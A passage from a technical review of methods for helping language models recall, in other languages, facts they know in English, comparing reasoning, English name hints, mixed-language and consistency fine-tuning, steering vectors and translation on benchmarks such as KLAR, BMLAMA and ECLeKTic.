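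For factual recall, the evidence on English reasoning is mixed. In the s1 models, allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy by 11.5 points on science and mathematics questions in a multilingual version of MMLU. As the limit on reasoning grew, accuracy on medical questions rose from 73.0% to 73.8% and then fell to 71.0%. On questions about food customs around the world, longer reasoning lowered accuracy substantially, even though the questions were in English. Forcing the models to reason in the language of the question didn't consistently help either.

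Two other results are more favourable. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gained far more on ECLeKTic from its thinking mode than the s1 models did on most kinds of knowledge. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) also report in *KoSimpleQA* that reasoning narrows the gap between languages on factual questions. The best open model they tested answered only 31.6% of their benchmark's 938 questions about Korean culture.

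The difference may come from the training. The s1 models learned to reason from 1,000 problems that call for calculation, and training on such problems doesn't teach a model to search its memory for a name. The s1 results therefore don't rule out gains in models with broader reasoning training.

### Supplying only the subject's English name

The Māori example suggests a much smaller change, putting only the name into English. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tests two ways of doing this on KLAR. One replaces the Japanese name with the English one, so the question about the capital of フランス begins with "France" and continues in Japanese. The other keeps the Japanese name and adds the English one in brackets, as in フランス (France). Either way, the model still has to answer in Japanese.

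The study covers 12 models and averages their accuracy over 17 languages. English accuracy can't exceed 100%, so dividing the gain by the distance to 100% gives a minimum for the gap closed. The last column does this for the version that adds the name:

| Model | Original prompt | English name replaces the original | English name added | Gap closed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 56% | 58% | 14% |
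| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 60% | 61% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 75% | 76% | 17% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 28% | 31% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 68% | 69% | 12% |

The true shares must be higher, since none of these models is likely to answer every question correctly in English. For example, if Llama 3.1 8B answered 85% of the questions correctly in English, adding the name would close about a third of its gap.

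Every prompt also contained three solved examples of the same kind of question in the same language. Because these examples already showed what sort of answer to give, an English name is unlikely to have helped mainly by signalling that the model should answer. This makes the gain easier to interpret than the one from Lu and colleagues' recall vector.

Adding the English name worked better than replacing the original name with it in all 12 models, so the original still carries useful information. As a partial control, the study also tested Spanish and Japanese names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the Spanish name raised accuracy to 75%, nearly as much as adding the English one, and adding the Japanese name raised it to 73%. Japanese names should be a poor hint for most of the 17 languages, so perhaps two of the five points gained with English names come from naming the subject twice.

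These figures also depend on having the correct English name. KLAR contains the names, but an ordinary user would have to look them up or ask the model, and asking wouldn't help if the model turned Māori into "Moli".

### Do names matter more than the rest of the question?

English names plausibly help because the Japanese name of a particular small country or musician may appear only a few times in a model's training text, while the Japanese for "Where is the capital of" appears often. KLAR uses only 20 relations, so their wording is nearly always common, but many of the names are rare. Names also change completely between scripts, and the gains from English names were especially large in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

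Some evidence fits this explanation. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* measures how well each model translates the names of subjects between two languages, and how often it answers the same questions correctly in both. Across 136 pairs of languages, the two measures correlated above 0.7 in every model. For the names of objects, which are the answers, the correlation was lower but still above 0.5. But a general weakness in one language would also produce such correlations, because it would hurt both translation and recall. The patching experiment by Gopal and colleagues is stronger evidence. The script of the names mattered far more there than the language of the question, but the task was to recognise two names for the same person, so names were bound to matter.

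Other evidence shows that names can't be the whole problem. Lu and colleagues found that the relation was also less likely to appear in the middle layers when the question wasn't in English. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entity study counts 142,000 cases in which the model failed to answer a question correctly in both of two languages. The model failed every attempt to translate the subject and the answer between those languages in only about 2,000 of all the cases tested. So in at least 98% of the failures, it could translate at least one of the two names in at least one direction.

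That is a lenient test of knowing a name, and some of those failures concern facts the model doesn't know in any language. But being able to translate a name is clearly not enough to recall a fact about it. The evidence supports adding English names as a fairly effective remedy that takes little effort, but it doesn't show that the names matter more than the rest of the question. Testing that would require translating only the name in one set of prompts and everything except the name in another, using the same facts.

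## What does fine-tuning recover?

Translating the question or adding an English name leaves the model unchanged, so it has to be repeated for every new question. Fine-tuning changes the weights once, and afterwards people can ask in their own language. However, its gains are harder to interpret, because further training can teach the model new facts or change how it answers, as well as improve its access to facts it already had.

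### Training on text that switches languages

Chua and colleagues use a method called mixed-language fine-tuning. They split English Wikipedia text into documents, sentences or chunks of a few words, then use Google Translate to put each unit into a language drawn at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. They also end a "sentence" at each comma, so many of these units are clauses. For example, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada, a city on the south bank of the Ottawa River" could become "Ottawa est la capitale du Canada, eine Stadt am Südufer des Ottawa River". They then train the model on this text with standard next-token prediction.

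Each unit appears in only one language, so the model never sees a sentence beside its translation, and the text stays about as long as the original. Jiang and colleagues tried a precursor in 2020, training a multilingual model on code-switched text for X-FACTR.

Chua and colleagues tested the method on the mixed-language MMLU exam that they had also used for translate-then-answer. The table shows accuracy with five English examples in the prompt:

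| Further training | Llama 2 7B, English exam | Llama 2 7B, mixed exam | Llama 3 8B, English exam | Llama 3 8B, mixed exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.88% | 35.23% | 65.00% | 50.99% |
| English text | 45.83% | 35.43% | 64.97% | 50.38% |
| Mixed by sentence | 45.95% | 36.80% | 65.06% | 54.45% |
| Mixed by word chunk | 46.15% | 37.35% | 64.91% | 54.46% |

After only 200 training steps on about 6,400 passages, Llama 3 8B gained 3.5 points, which closes a quarter of the gap to its score on the English exam. Without examples in the prompt, word-level mixing raised its score from 48.62% to 50.88%, closing about a fifth of the gap, while its English score stayed near 60%. Training on the English version of the same text didn't help, so the gain comes from the mixing, not from more training on Wikipedia.

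The mixed exam probably overstates this method's benefit, though, because the models are biased against options in a different language. Fine-tuning on text that keeps switching languages could weaken that bias without improving recall.

The Harry Potter quiz avoids this problem because each version is entirely in one language. It has 157 questions about characters and 143 about spell types. For this test, Chua and colleagues trained the models on WikiText-2, a smaller set of Wikipedia articles in which a keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells. Training on the mixed version raised scores in all five languages more than training on the English version did. Scores also rose in eleven languages that weren't in the training text, including Chinese, Amharic and Bengali.

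The training text is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers. But scores also rose in English, where there was no language barrier to remove, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than removing that barrier, such as greater skill at multiple-choice questions. Chua and colleagues published these results only as charts, without exact figures.

### Facts taught only in English

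Chua and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training the models on English Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter and then quizzing them in all five languages. Scores rose, but the models still did best in English. Training on a mixed-language version of the same articles gave better results overall. Spreading new facts over several languages from the start therefore seems to help, even if each sentence appears in only one language.

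The scoring makes it harder to measure how much better the models did in English on questions about the 200 invented authors. After the English training, the models tended to reply in English whatever the language of the question, so Chua and colleagues scored each reply by how many words it shared with the English answer. A correct reply in French would therefore have scored badly. The Harry Potter quiz avoids this problem because its answers are letters, but the models had surely read about Harry Potter in several languages before the experiment.

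### Mixed text or parallel text?

Later work mostly supports mixing. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) replaced the subject of an English statement with its name in another language and checked whether the model's predictions changed. Consistency showed the most promising improvements in models with code-switched training or training that explicitly matches words across languages, while training on parallel samples helped little. The test measures only consistency, so a model could do well on it while being wrong both times.

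Mixing can also begin in pre-training. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 60 billion tokens, with 100 times as much text in one language as in the other. Adding artificial code-switched text improved transfer between the languages more than adding 20 times as much ordinary text.

Training on parallel text can make a model worse at stating facts. In one experiment, *PolyFact* continued the pretraining of two models on transcripts of TED talks, with several translations of each passage placed together. On KLAR's questions, which the models answered in their own words, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B then fell by 8.8 points in the languages of the training text and by 12.0 points in others. The accuracy of OLMo 2 7B, which was trained mostly on English, fell by 7.5 and 5.0 points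 respectively, although it could still pick out the right answer to multiple-choice questions about facts about as well as before.

Chua and colleagues could have missed any similar damage from mixed-language fine-tuning, because they scored their models only on multiple choice, apart from the questions about invented authors. None of the later studies discussed here repeats their recipe on factual questions that require a written answer.

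### Tuning forty attention heads

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, change a much smaller part of the model. They study questions that chain two facts, such as "What is the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship?" The model correctly answers Washington when asked in English, but answers Toronto when asked in Italian.

To find the cause, they use attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Instead of copying each component's output from the good run into the bad one and running the model again, they estimate what the copy would do:

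estimated effect = sensitivity of the score · (output in the good run − output in the bad run)

The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Its sensitivity to a component is its gradient with respect to that component's output. One backward pass gives these gradients for every component.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the facts are stored in neurons that all the languages share, and that the errors come from the attention heads that should connect the question to those neurons. One head picks up the neurons for the United States in the English run but those for Canada in the Italian run. When they strengthened the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the Italian answer changed to Washington.

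This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but the experimenters supplied the missing step themselves by choosing which country to strengthen. The diagnosis also explains only the model's first mistake, which was choosing the wrong country. The model then made a second mistake by answering Toronto, which isn't the capital of Canada.

For the repair, they ranked the heads of Qwen 2.5 7B by estimated effect and trained only the top 40 of its 784, which hold less than 2% of the model's parameters. The training data were 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in English and wrongly in Japanese. As a control, they trained the 100 lowest-ranked heads on the same data. The test had 1,000 other questions in each language:

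| Language | Before | After tuning the top 40 heads | After tuning the bottom 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (trained) | 9.99% | 20.28% | 17.05% |
| English | 23.02% | 27.41% | 26.67% |
| Italian | 19.96% | 22.05% | 21.53% |
| Chinese | 19.36% | 21.19% | 20.29% |
| Vietnamese | 18.15% | 21.38% | 20.31% |
| Polish | 11.94% | 14.01% | 13.27% |
| Arabic | 11.57% | 13.58% | 12.67% |
| Hebrew | 8.77% | 9.20% | 8.86% |
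| Average | 15.34% | 18.64% | 17.58% |

The gains extend to languages not used in training. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven training languages, and accuracy rose in all 42 pairings of a training language with a different test language.

It is much less clear that they repaired the fault they had diagnosed. Tuning the 100 heads that supposedly matter least produced two-thirds of the average gain (2.24 points of 3.30), though it adjusted more heads. English gained more than any of the six other untrained languages, and its average lead over them grew from 8.1 points to 10.5. Training on Arabic raised Vietnamese by 5.6 points but Arabic by only 3.7. These results would all make sense if the model had mainly become better at two-step questions in general.

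The method lowered scores on general tests by less than a point on average, although the score on the Japanese version of MMLU fell by 3.9 points. Sun and colleagues compare this with training the whole model on the same data, which lowered its English MMLU score from 74.7% to 6.1%. That is far below chance, so the model had presumably stopped giving answers in the expected form, and this baseline is a poor guide to the effects of careful fine-tuning. In *PolyFact*, ordinary training with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, lowered scores on a similar exam by at most about three points.

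### Rewarding agreement between languages

Most of the methods from 2025 and 2026 train a model to give the same answer in every language. Many of them use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to one question, with one answer marked as better. If p is an answer's current probability and p₀ its probability before training, the loss for one pair is:

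loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with their starting probabilities.

To decide which answer is better without knowing the correct one, *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) asks the model each question several times in several languages and takes the most common answer. It then pairs that answer with the ones that disagree. On X-CSQA, a test of common sense, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese and from 49.2% to 53.6% in Japanese.

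CALM's voting works only if the majority answer is usually right. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested CALM with more languages, some of which their models handled poorly. On BMLAMA, a set of short factual statements with a list of possible answers, the winning answer was correct only 39% to 47% of the time, and CALM raised accuracy by at most about 2 points in the three models tested. Always treating the English answer as the better one raised accuracy by 2 to 18 points, depending on the model.

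Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, do without votes and pairs. Their method, direct consistency optimisation (DCO), trains the model toward a blend of its own probabilities in two languages. For a question in Chinese, the target is:

target(answer) ∝ p₀(answer, asked in Chinese) · p₀(same answer, asked in English)^β

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada. In English it gives Ottawa a probability of 0.8, Toronto 0.1 and Montreal 0.1, and in Chinese it gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 1, multiplying each city's two probabilities gives 0.24, 0.06 and 0.01. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives Ottawa 77%, which changes the Chinese answer from Toronto to Ottawa. The combined answer follows the more confident language, even when that language's answer is wrong.

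The model's confidence is a fair guide to whether its answer is right. When Qwen 2.5 14B was wrong on a multilingual version of MMLU, it spread its probability over the options much more evenly than when it was right (an average entropy of 0.98 against 0.41). Liu and colleagues calculate that the ideal blend of languages would score 77.0% on this test, compared with the model's 72.5% in English and average of 58.1% in other languages. Since the blend would beat English alone, the other languages can correct some English errors too.

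On BMLAMA, DCO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B outside English from 35.8% to 53.4%, closing 69% of the gap to its original English accuracy of 61.2%, with no right answers in the training data. English accuracy also rose, to 68.4%. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, gains on BMLAMA ranged from 13 to 20 points.

None of these studies reports how many right answers the training made wrong, but one result from Liu and colleagues suggests the number could be large. They aligned English with Swahili, using a higher β for Swahili so that English would stay mostly fixed. The model then changed its answer to 54% of the Swahili questions, for a net gain of only 4.2 points. Many of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, but many could also have made right answers wrong.

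### Do the gains reach new facts, relations and languages?

The BMLAMA results all come from facts absent from training, but the relations and the lists of possible answers were the same as in training. A model could therefore improve by learning which answers are common. In an early version of the dataset for *PolyFact*, a program that always picked the option most often correct elsewhere scored 70% without using a language model. With new wrong options, it scored 29%. DCO doesn't train on correct answers, but combining a model's predictions across many languages could still improve its estimate of which answers are likely.

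Much of the gain disappears when the relations or the format differ between training and testing. Qi and colleagues trained models on BMLAMA and tested them on multilingual MMLU, where consistency and accuracy barely changed. Training on X-CSQA, which has lettered options like MMLU, raised consistency on MMLU by 4 to 7 points. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, and its accuracy outside English rose by 12 points in college mathematics and by 4 in anatomy. Economics questions can't have taught it anatomy, but all the questions were lettered and came from the same exam, so the model may mostly have learned to choose letters in Japanese as it does in English.

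*PolyFact* provides the best test of how far the effects of fine-tuning extend beyond the training data. The models were trained on 56,324 multiple-choice questions in twelve languages, but had to write their own answers to KLAR's questions. The comparison excludes facts and relations that also occur in the training data, and ten of KLAR's seventeen languages were not used in training.

The study compares four methods. Supervised training shows the model the right answers. DCO works as described above, and CM-Align uses preference pairs to bring the model's answers in other languages closer to its English ones. The fourth method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight sets of answers to each question, each with one answer in each of twelve languages. A right answer earns 1 point, an answer that matches none of the options loses half a point, and a set that is right in all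 twelve languages earns an extra point. Training then makes the higher-scoring sets more likely.

| Method | OLMo 2 7B, trained languages | OLMo 2 7B, other languages | Qwen 2.5 7B, trained languages | Qwen 2.5 7B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.6% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Supervised training | 25.9% | 13.0% | 50.5% | 39.9% |
| DCO | 30.9% | 17.3% | 47.1% | 35.9% |
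| CM-Align | 36.4% | 22.2% | 53.3% | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 44.0% |

Gains can extend to new facts, relations and languages at once. In Qwen, reinforcement learning raised accuracy in the ten untrained languages by an average of 8.2 points, equal to about a fifth of their original gap with English. Much of this came from Korean, which rose from 24.7% to 48.1%, but the other nine languages still gained 6.5 points on average.

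The ranking of the methods depends on the answer format. Supervised training gave the largest gains on the study's own multiple-choice questions but improved written answers only a little. DCO did not improve Qwen's written answers. It also added only about 2 points on BMLAMA when the training questions came from *PolyFact*, whereas Qi and colleagues gained 15 points with a closely related Qwen model by training on BMLAMA itself.

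The reinforcement-learning gains in *PolyFact* are less impressive than its table suggests. An appendix attributes most of them to a drop in incoherent answers, such as a random number, a mixture of languages or the word "what", which were the most common failure before the training. Lu and colleagues found the same stray "what" in runs that their vectors corrected. Both methods seem to have worked mostly by getting the model to give an answer at all, which was then often correct.

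Fine-tuning introduced nearly as many wrong-language answers as it fixed. In French and Spanish, most of the new errors were on relations whose answers are proper names. According to the appendix, these errors came from the training answers, which were taken from Wikidata, where a person or company often has only an English label. The training therefore rewarded the model for giving English names.

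Training for agreement doesn't always narrow the gap either. In OLMo, reinforcement learning raised the English score by 10.9 points, more than the average gain in the other languages. Liu and colleagues ran their own small reinforcement-learning experiment with English and Chinese, letting Qwen 2.5 7B reason before it chose an answer on MMLU. The English score rose by 3.9 points and the Chinese score by 0.9. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar reward for agreement, but for reasoning problems whose answers, such as numbers, look the same in every language.

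### Teaching a model how to search its memory

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may be enough to change how a reasoning model searches for a fact. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) analysed five such models' answers to ECLeKTic and a similar set of questions. After allowing for how well each model reads each language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the fact's source language. Sharing a language family made no clear difference.

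They then trained two models to first consider what a name in the question might have been before translation or transliteration. The models started to reason this way, but the gains were small. On ECLeKTic, Qwen3-30B improved from 18.1% to 18.9% overall, and from 15.1% to 16.3% in languages that don't use the Latin script.

The training could hardly have achieved much more this way. In a separate experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues put the original name directly into the models' reasoning, so the models didn't need to guess it. Accuracy on questions that cross scripts rose by only 2.1 points, averaged over three models. If the models hold more of these facts than that gain reflects, something other than the name is preventing the models from recalling them.

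They suggest that reinforcement learning might work better than imitating examples. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this in English. Reasoning models recalled slightly more facts when told to think step by step, though the same instruction didn't help them in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved their recall further, so the usual training on mathematics had evidently not taught them to recall facts as well as they could. These studies didn't test whether such training in English would also help with questions in Japanese or Swahili.

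## Which method recovers most on the same facts?

The published gains can't be used to rank these methods, even when two studies use the same facts. On KLAR, the shortcut by Wang and colleagues raised Llama 2's accuracy in Japanese by 7.4 points, while the two vectors by Lu and colleagues raised Llama 3.2 3B's by 36.5. The smaller model had more room to improve, since Llama 2 already answered 63% of the Japanese questions correctly and a gain of 36.5 points would have taken it to 99.6%.

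Studies also differ in what they count as a right answer, whether the prompt contains examples, and how carefully they tune each method. A fair comparison needs one team to run several methods on the same model and questions. Three studies compare different kinds of methods this way.

### The shortcut against translation and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut against three alternatives on KLAR, and the shortcut gave the highest accuracy in both models. With no intervention, accuracy averaged across languages, including English, was 71.47% in Llama 2 and 43.24% in BLOOM. The shortcut raised these averages to 76.08% and 51.67%. Fine-tuning gave 72.26% and 31.73%. Translating each question into English with Google Translate, and the answer back, gave 53.88% and 28.03%. Using the logit lens to read the top token at a late layer, then translating that token, gave 13.93% and 15.68%.

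The shortcut recovered the most facts in both models, but all three methods it was compared with were weaker than they needed to be. The clearest case is the late-layer reading, which takes only one token even though many names have several. Even in English, where there is nothing to translate, it scored only 43% in Llama 2, compared with 81% for the model's normal output. The Llama 2 reading was also taken at layer 30, after the conversion to the query language has begun, so the top token was often no longer English. In Japanese the score was 0.13%. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the English answer was present earlier.

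Fine-tuning barely improved Llama 2, which is odd because the test included all the facts it was trained on. The training set had 25 facts per relation in each language, and these make up about a third of the test score. After 20 passes over them, the model should have answered most of them correctly. So it either failed to learn these facts or got worse on the others.

Fine-tuning looks even worse in the appendix, where its scores for Llama 2 in the twelve languages average 68.5% rather than 72.26%. That 68.5% is below the unmodified model's average. Only Japanese and Russian improved, each by about half a point. Wang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. They also searched widely for the shortcut's best settings but list only one learning rate per model for fine-tuning. The comparison shows that one small training run did badly, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't compete.

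Translation is the most informative of the three. Perfect translation would give Llama 2 its English score of 81.41% in every language, so any shortfall must come from the translations or from the scoring. Wang and colleagues blame translators that struggle with names, especially in languages very unlike English. Their own figures for Llama 2 point nearly the other way:

| Query language | Asked directly | Through English | Change (points) |
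|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 53.88% | 60.38% | +6.5 |
| Japanese | 63.05% | 59.59% | −3.5 |
| Hungarian | 75.69% | 64.60% | −11.1 |
| French | 78.14% | 53.27% | −24.9 |
| Spanish | 78.44% | 47.77% | −30.7 |
| Vietnamese | 73.26% | 39.07% | −34.2 |

The other five languages fall between Chinese and Vietnamese. In Chinese, translation helped nearly as much as the shortcut, which gained 7.5 points. If Google Translate can handle Chinese names, it is unlikely to mistranslate two in five Spanish answers. The Spanish losses more likely arise because translating an answer back from English can produce a different form of the right word. For example, "Catholic" can become "católico", "católica" or "catolicismo", and a strict comparison accepts only the form in the dataset.

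Errors in the dataset may add to the losses. Manev inspected KLAR by hand and found wrong answers and translation errors. Scoring the English answers before translating them back would show how much accuracy that translation loses, but Wang and colleagues don't report that figure.

### The two vectors against simpler methods

Lu and colleagues compared their two vectors with the three-step translation chain, with fine-tuning, and with putting five worked examples in the prompt. They report the results in charts, without exact figures. The combined vectors beat the translation chain in every language. Fine-tuning beat the vectors overall, though the vectors came close in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The five examples also beat the vectors.

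The chain did worse even though it was scored more leniently. Lu and colleagues accepted its answer if the right token appeared anywhere in the first five, but when they asked the model directly, the right token had to come first.

Fine-tuning used 962 training questions and ran for 30 epochs, keeping the version that did best on separate validation questions. The test questions were new but came from the same ten relations. A second test used different relations for training and testing. In that test, the vectors were competitive with fine-tuning and still clearly ahead of the translation chain. This suggests that part of fine-tuning's lead in the first test came from learning which answers each relation takes.

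Prompts with five examples lead to more right answers than the recall vector does, even though the vector is an average taken from prompts of that kind. At layer 16, the relation word ranks first more often with the vector than with the examples. A stronger signal in the middle layers therefore doesn't guarantee more right answers.

Users can't be expected to write five examples every time they look up a fact, as Lu and colleagues point out, but a developer could add a fixed set to every prompt. However, the examples they tested always came from the same relation as the question, whereas the vector is the same for all relations. A fairer comparison would use five examples about other relations, which they didn't test.

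On average, the translation vector closed 28% of the gap to the original English accuracy, the recall vector closed 47%, and the two together closed 51%. The results varied widely between languages. Together, the vectors closed 67% of the gap in Chinese, 50% in Japanese, 37% in Korean and only 13% in French. They closed 66% in Spanish, but that figure depends on the doubtful starting score for that language.

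The ranking changes if English accuracy is also measured with the vector applied. The translation vector then leaves a smaller gap than the recall vector (27.4 points against 32.8), but only because it lowers English accuracy while the recall vector raises it. A method shouldn't get credit for making English worse, so the original English score is the better baseline.

Measuring recovery as a share of the gap doesn't work when the gap is small. In BLOOM, the shortcut raised accuracy in languages other than English by 7.9 points, but the gap had been only 4.2 points, so it "closed" 190% of the gap.

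### Persona prompts, steering and adapters

Manev compared prompting, steering and training on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, but in the opposite direction. The questions are in English, and the aim is to make the model answer as it would if asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions have more than one acceptable answer. For example, the chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of more than one country during his life, and France is one of the answers listed for him. Switching the model from one acceptable answer to another doesn't correct an error, so the study measures how far each method shifts the answers but doesn't directly measure how many missed facts it recovers.

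To measure the shift, Manev asked each question many times and compared the spread of answers in English with the spread in the other language. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Averaged over the three languages and three ways of choosing the questions, the distance started at 0.597. The four methods brought it down to similar levels:

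- A persona prompt, which tells the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the country, reached 0.528.
- A steering vector, built from pairs of answers preferred in English and in the other language, reached 0.531.
- An adapter (a small set of added weights) trained on the same pairs with DPO also reached 0.531.
- An adapter trained on everyday cultural scenarios instead of facts reached 0.548.

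The tests had only about 8 to 25 subjects per language, so the first three are effectively tied.

The methods differ more in their side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no change, steering changed the distance by 0.018 on average, five times as much as the persona prompt (0.003), and mostly in the wrong direction. One Bulgarian vector made the match worse for 182 subjects and better for 36. The adapters changed the distance least, by about 0.002.

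Steering was also very sensitive to its settings. Manev tried 48 layers and 15 strengths for each vector. Even within German, the best choice ranged from layer 24 at strength 2 to layer 45 at strength 30, depending on how the answer pairs were selected. This is consistent with how INCLINE damaged Qwen when its strength was fixed in advance.

A final test measured whether the methods also improved answers to 50 everyday scenarios per language, such as what to do with a dozen empty plastic bottles. In Germany, the expected answer is to return them to the shop for the deposit. Without sampling, the unmodified model chose the local answer 33% of the time. The persona prompt raised this to 86%, while steering and the adapter trained on facts left it at about 33%.

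Manev concludes that the persona prompt is the best method overall. But the transfer test makes it look better than it is, because only the prompted model is told which country's customs the questions are about. The prompt names the country, and the questions don't. The side effects are a better reason to prefer prompting to steering.

### The results in one table

Rows are comparable only if they use the same model and data. For Llama 2 and BLOOM, the gains here exclude English, so they differ a little from the published averages. For Gemma, a more negative number means a larger shift toward the other language's answers.

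| Model and data | Method | Gain outside English | Effect on English | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B / BLOOM 560M, KLAR | Shortcut | +4.7 / +7.9 points | +3.7 / +11.4 points | Access to internal vectors; known answers in each language |
| Same | Fine-tuning | −3.1 / −12.9 points | −1.0 / +3.2 points | Training on 25 facts per relation and language |
| Same | Translation into English and back | −18.3 / −17.8 points | None | Two machine translations per question |
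| Same | Translating the late-layer token | −59.4 / −28.8 points | −38.4 / −20.0 points | Access to internal vectors; one translation |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ten relations | Translation vector | +11.4 points | −2.4 points | Access to internal vectors; a set of sample questions |
| Same | Recall vector | +19.3 points | +10.9 points | Same |
| Same | Both vectors | +21.2 points | +2.4 points | Same |
| Same | Three-step translation | Below both vectors | Does not apply | Three model runs per question |
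| Same | Fine-tuning | Above both vectors | No exact figure | Training on 962 questions |
| Same | Five examples | Above both vectors | Higher | A longer prompt; examples for each relation |
| Gemma 3 12B, facts with differing answers | Persona prompt | Does not apply (distance −0.069) | Ordinary facts shift by 0.003 | One added instruction |
| Same | Steering vector | Does not apply (distance −0.066) | Ordinary facts shift by 0.018 | Access to internal vectors; a search over 720 settings |
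| Same | Adapter trained on facts | Does not apply (distance −0.066) | Ordinary facts shift by 0.002 | Training for each language |
| Same | Adapter trained on scenarios | Does not apply (distance −0.049) | Ordinary facts shift by 0.002 | Training for each language |

Fine-tuning is the best method or close to it in one study and worse than doing nothing in another. Nobody has run the shortcut and the two vectors, which both work on internal vectors, on the same model, although both teams have used KLAR and the experiment would take little work.

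### Why translation helps in some studies and hurts in others

The results for translation vary even more. It lowered Llama 2's and BLOOM's scores outside English by about 18 points, but it helped the models that Diskind and colleagues tested, and it beat steering by a wide margin in the INCLINE study.

Part of the difference comes from the models. Most of the models Diskind and colleagues tested were far larger than Llama 2 7B, and they did all three steps in one reply, with the original question still in context. A model with a Spanish question about someone's religion in its context has a good chance of putting "Catholic" into the right form, while Google Translate, given only the single word, has no context for choosing the form.

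But weak models can't fully explain the Llama 2 results, because Google did the translating and the model's English accuracy was high. Scoring probably matters more there. Diskind and colleagues accepted any wording equivalent to the right answer. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the unfinished prompts also contributed to the poor results.

Tests whose answers are numbers or labels offer a partial check, because those answers don't need translating back. On mathematics and sentence-comparison tasks of this kind, Kirtane and Huang found that steering and explicit translation reached similar accuracy. The INCLINE result is harder to explain, because it also relied on exact matches and translation still scored much higher.

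### Comparisons on newer models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a benchmark that tests translation, fine-tuning and changes to internal vectors on the same missed facts with a current model. Such a benchmark would need open-weight models, because outside researchers can't change the internal vectors of closed ones. The 2026 comparisons mostly cover a single type of method. *PolyFact* compares ways of training 7-billion-parameter models, and Diskind and colleagues compare prompts.

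Unlike the three head-to-head studies, the comparison of prompts controls for the number of tokens used. Some of the strategies run a question through thirteen languages, or let the model choose a language thirteen times, and then combine the answers. Gains on ECLeKTic reached 21 points across all the strategies. Diskind and colleagues also asked each question thirteen times in its own language, and found that switching languages gained more for the same number of tokens.

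Asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers can compete with other methods. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Combining several answers, for example by taking the most common one, raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. This requires no translation, training or access to the model's internals.

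One of their examples is a question about when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. The right answer is 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time when it always took its most likely next token, but when it sampled at the default setting, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. A single answer can therefore miss a fact that several answers together would reveal. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues compare their methods with a vote of this kind, so it is unclear how much of their gains a user could get by repeating the question.

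If a model can reason before answering, the baseline should also include reasoning. When Bajpai and colleagues turned on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its HAT score on ECLeKTic rose from 60.4 to 81.7. A vector or fine-tuning recipe that helps a model without thinking may have much less left to recover once thinking is on.

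## Were the recovered facts already in the model, or did the intervention produce them?

When a model that answered "Toronto" in Chinese switches to "Ottawa" after an intervention, there are four possible explanations. The weights may already have linked Canada to Ottawa, and the intervention helped the model use that link. The intervention may have made the model treat the prompt as a question that calls for a city, which it hadn't done before. The intervention may also have brought "Ottawa" into the run from outside. Finally, training may have taught the model the fact or how to guess better.

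A recovery rate counts all of these alike, but they predict different things:

| Source of the gain | Where the gain should appear | Effect on English |
|---|---|---|
| Better route to a stored fact | Facts the model can state in English, including those with rare answers | Little change |
| Task recognition | Prompts the model had not treated as questions; almost any cue to answer should help | A rise if some English prompts were unclear too |
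| Answer carried in | Wherever the English run was right; where it was wrong, the same wrong answer appears | None |
| New fact or better guess | Facts in the training data and frequent answers, including facts the model missed in English | A rise |

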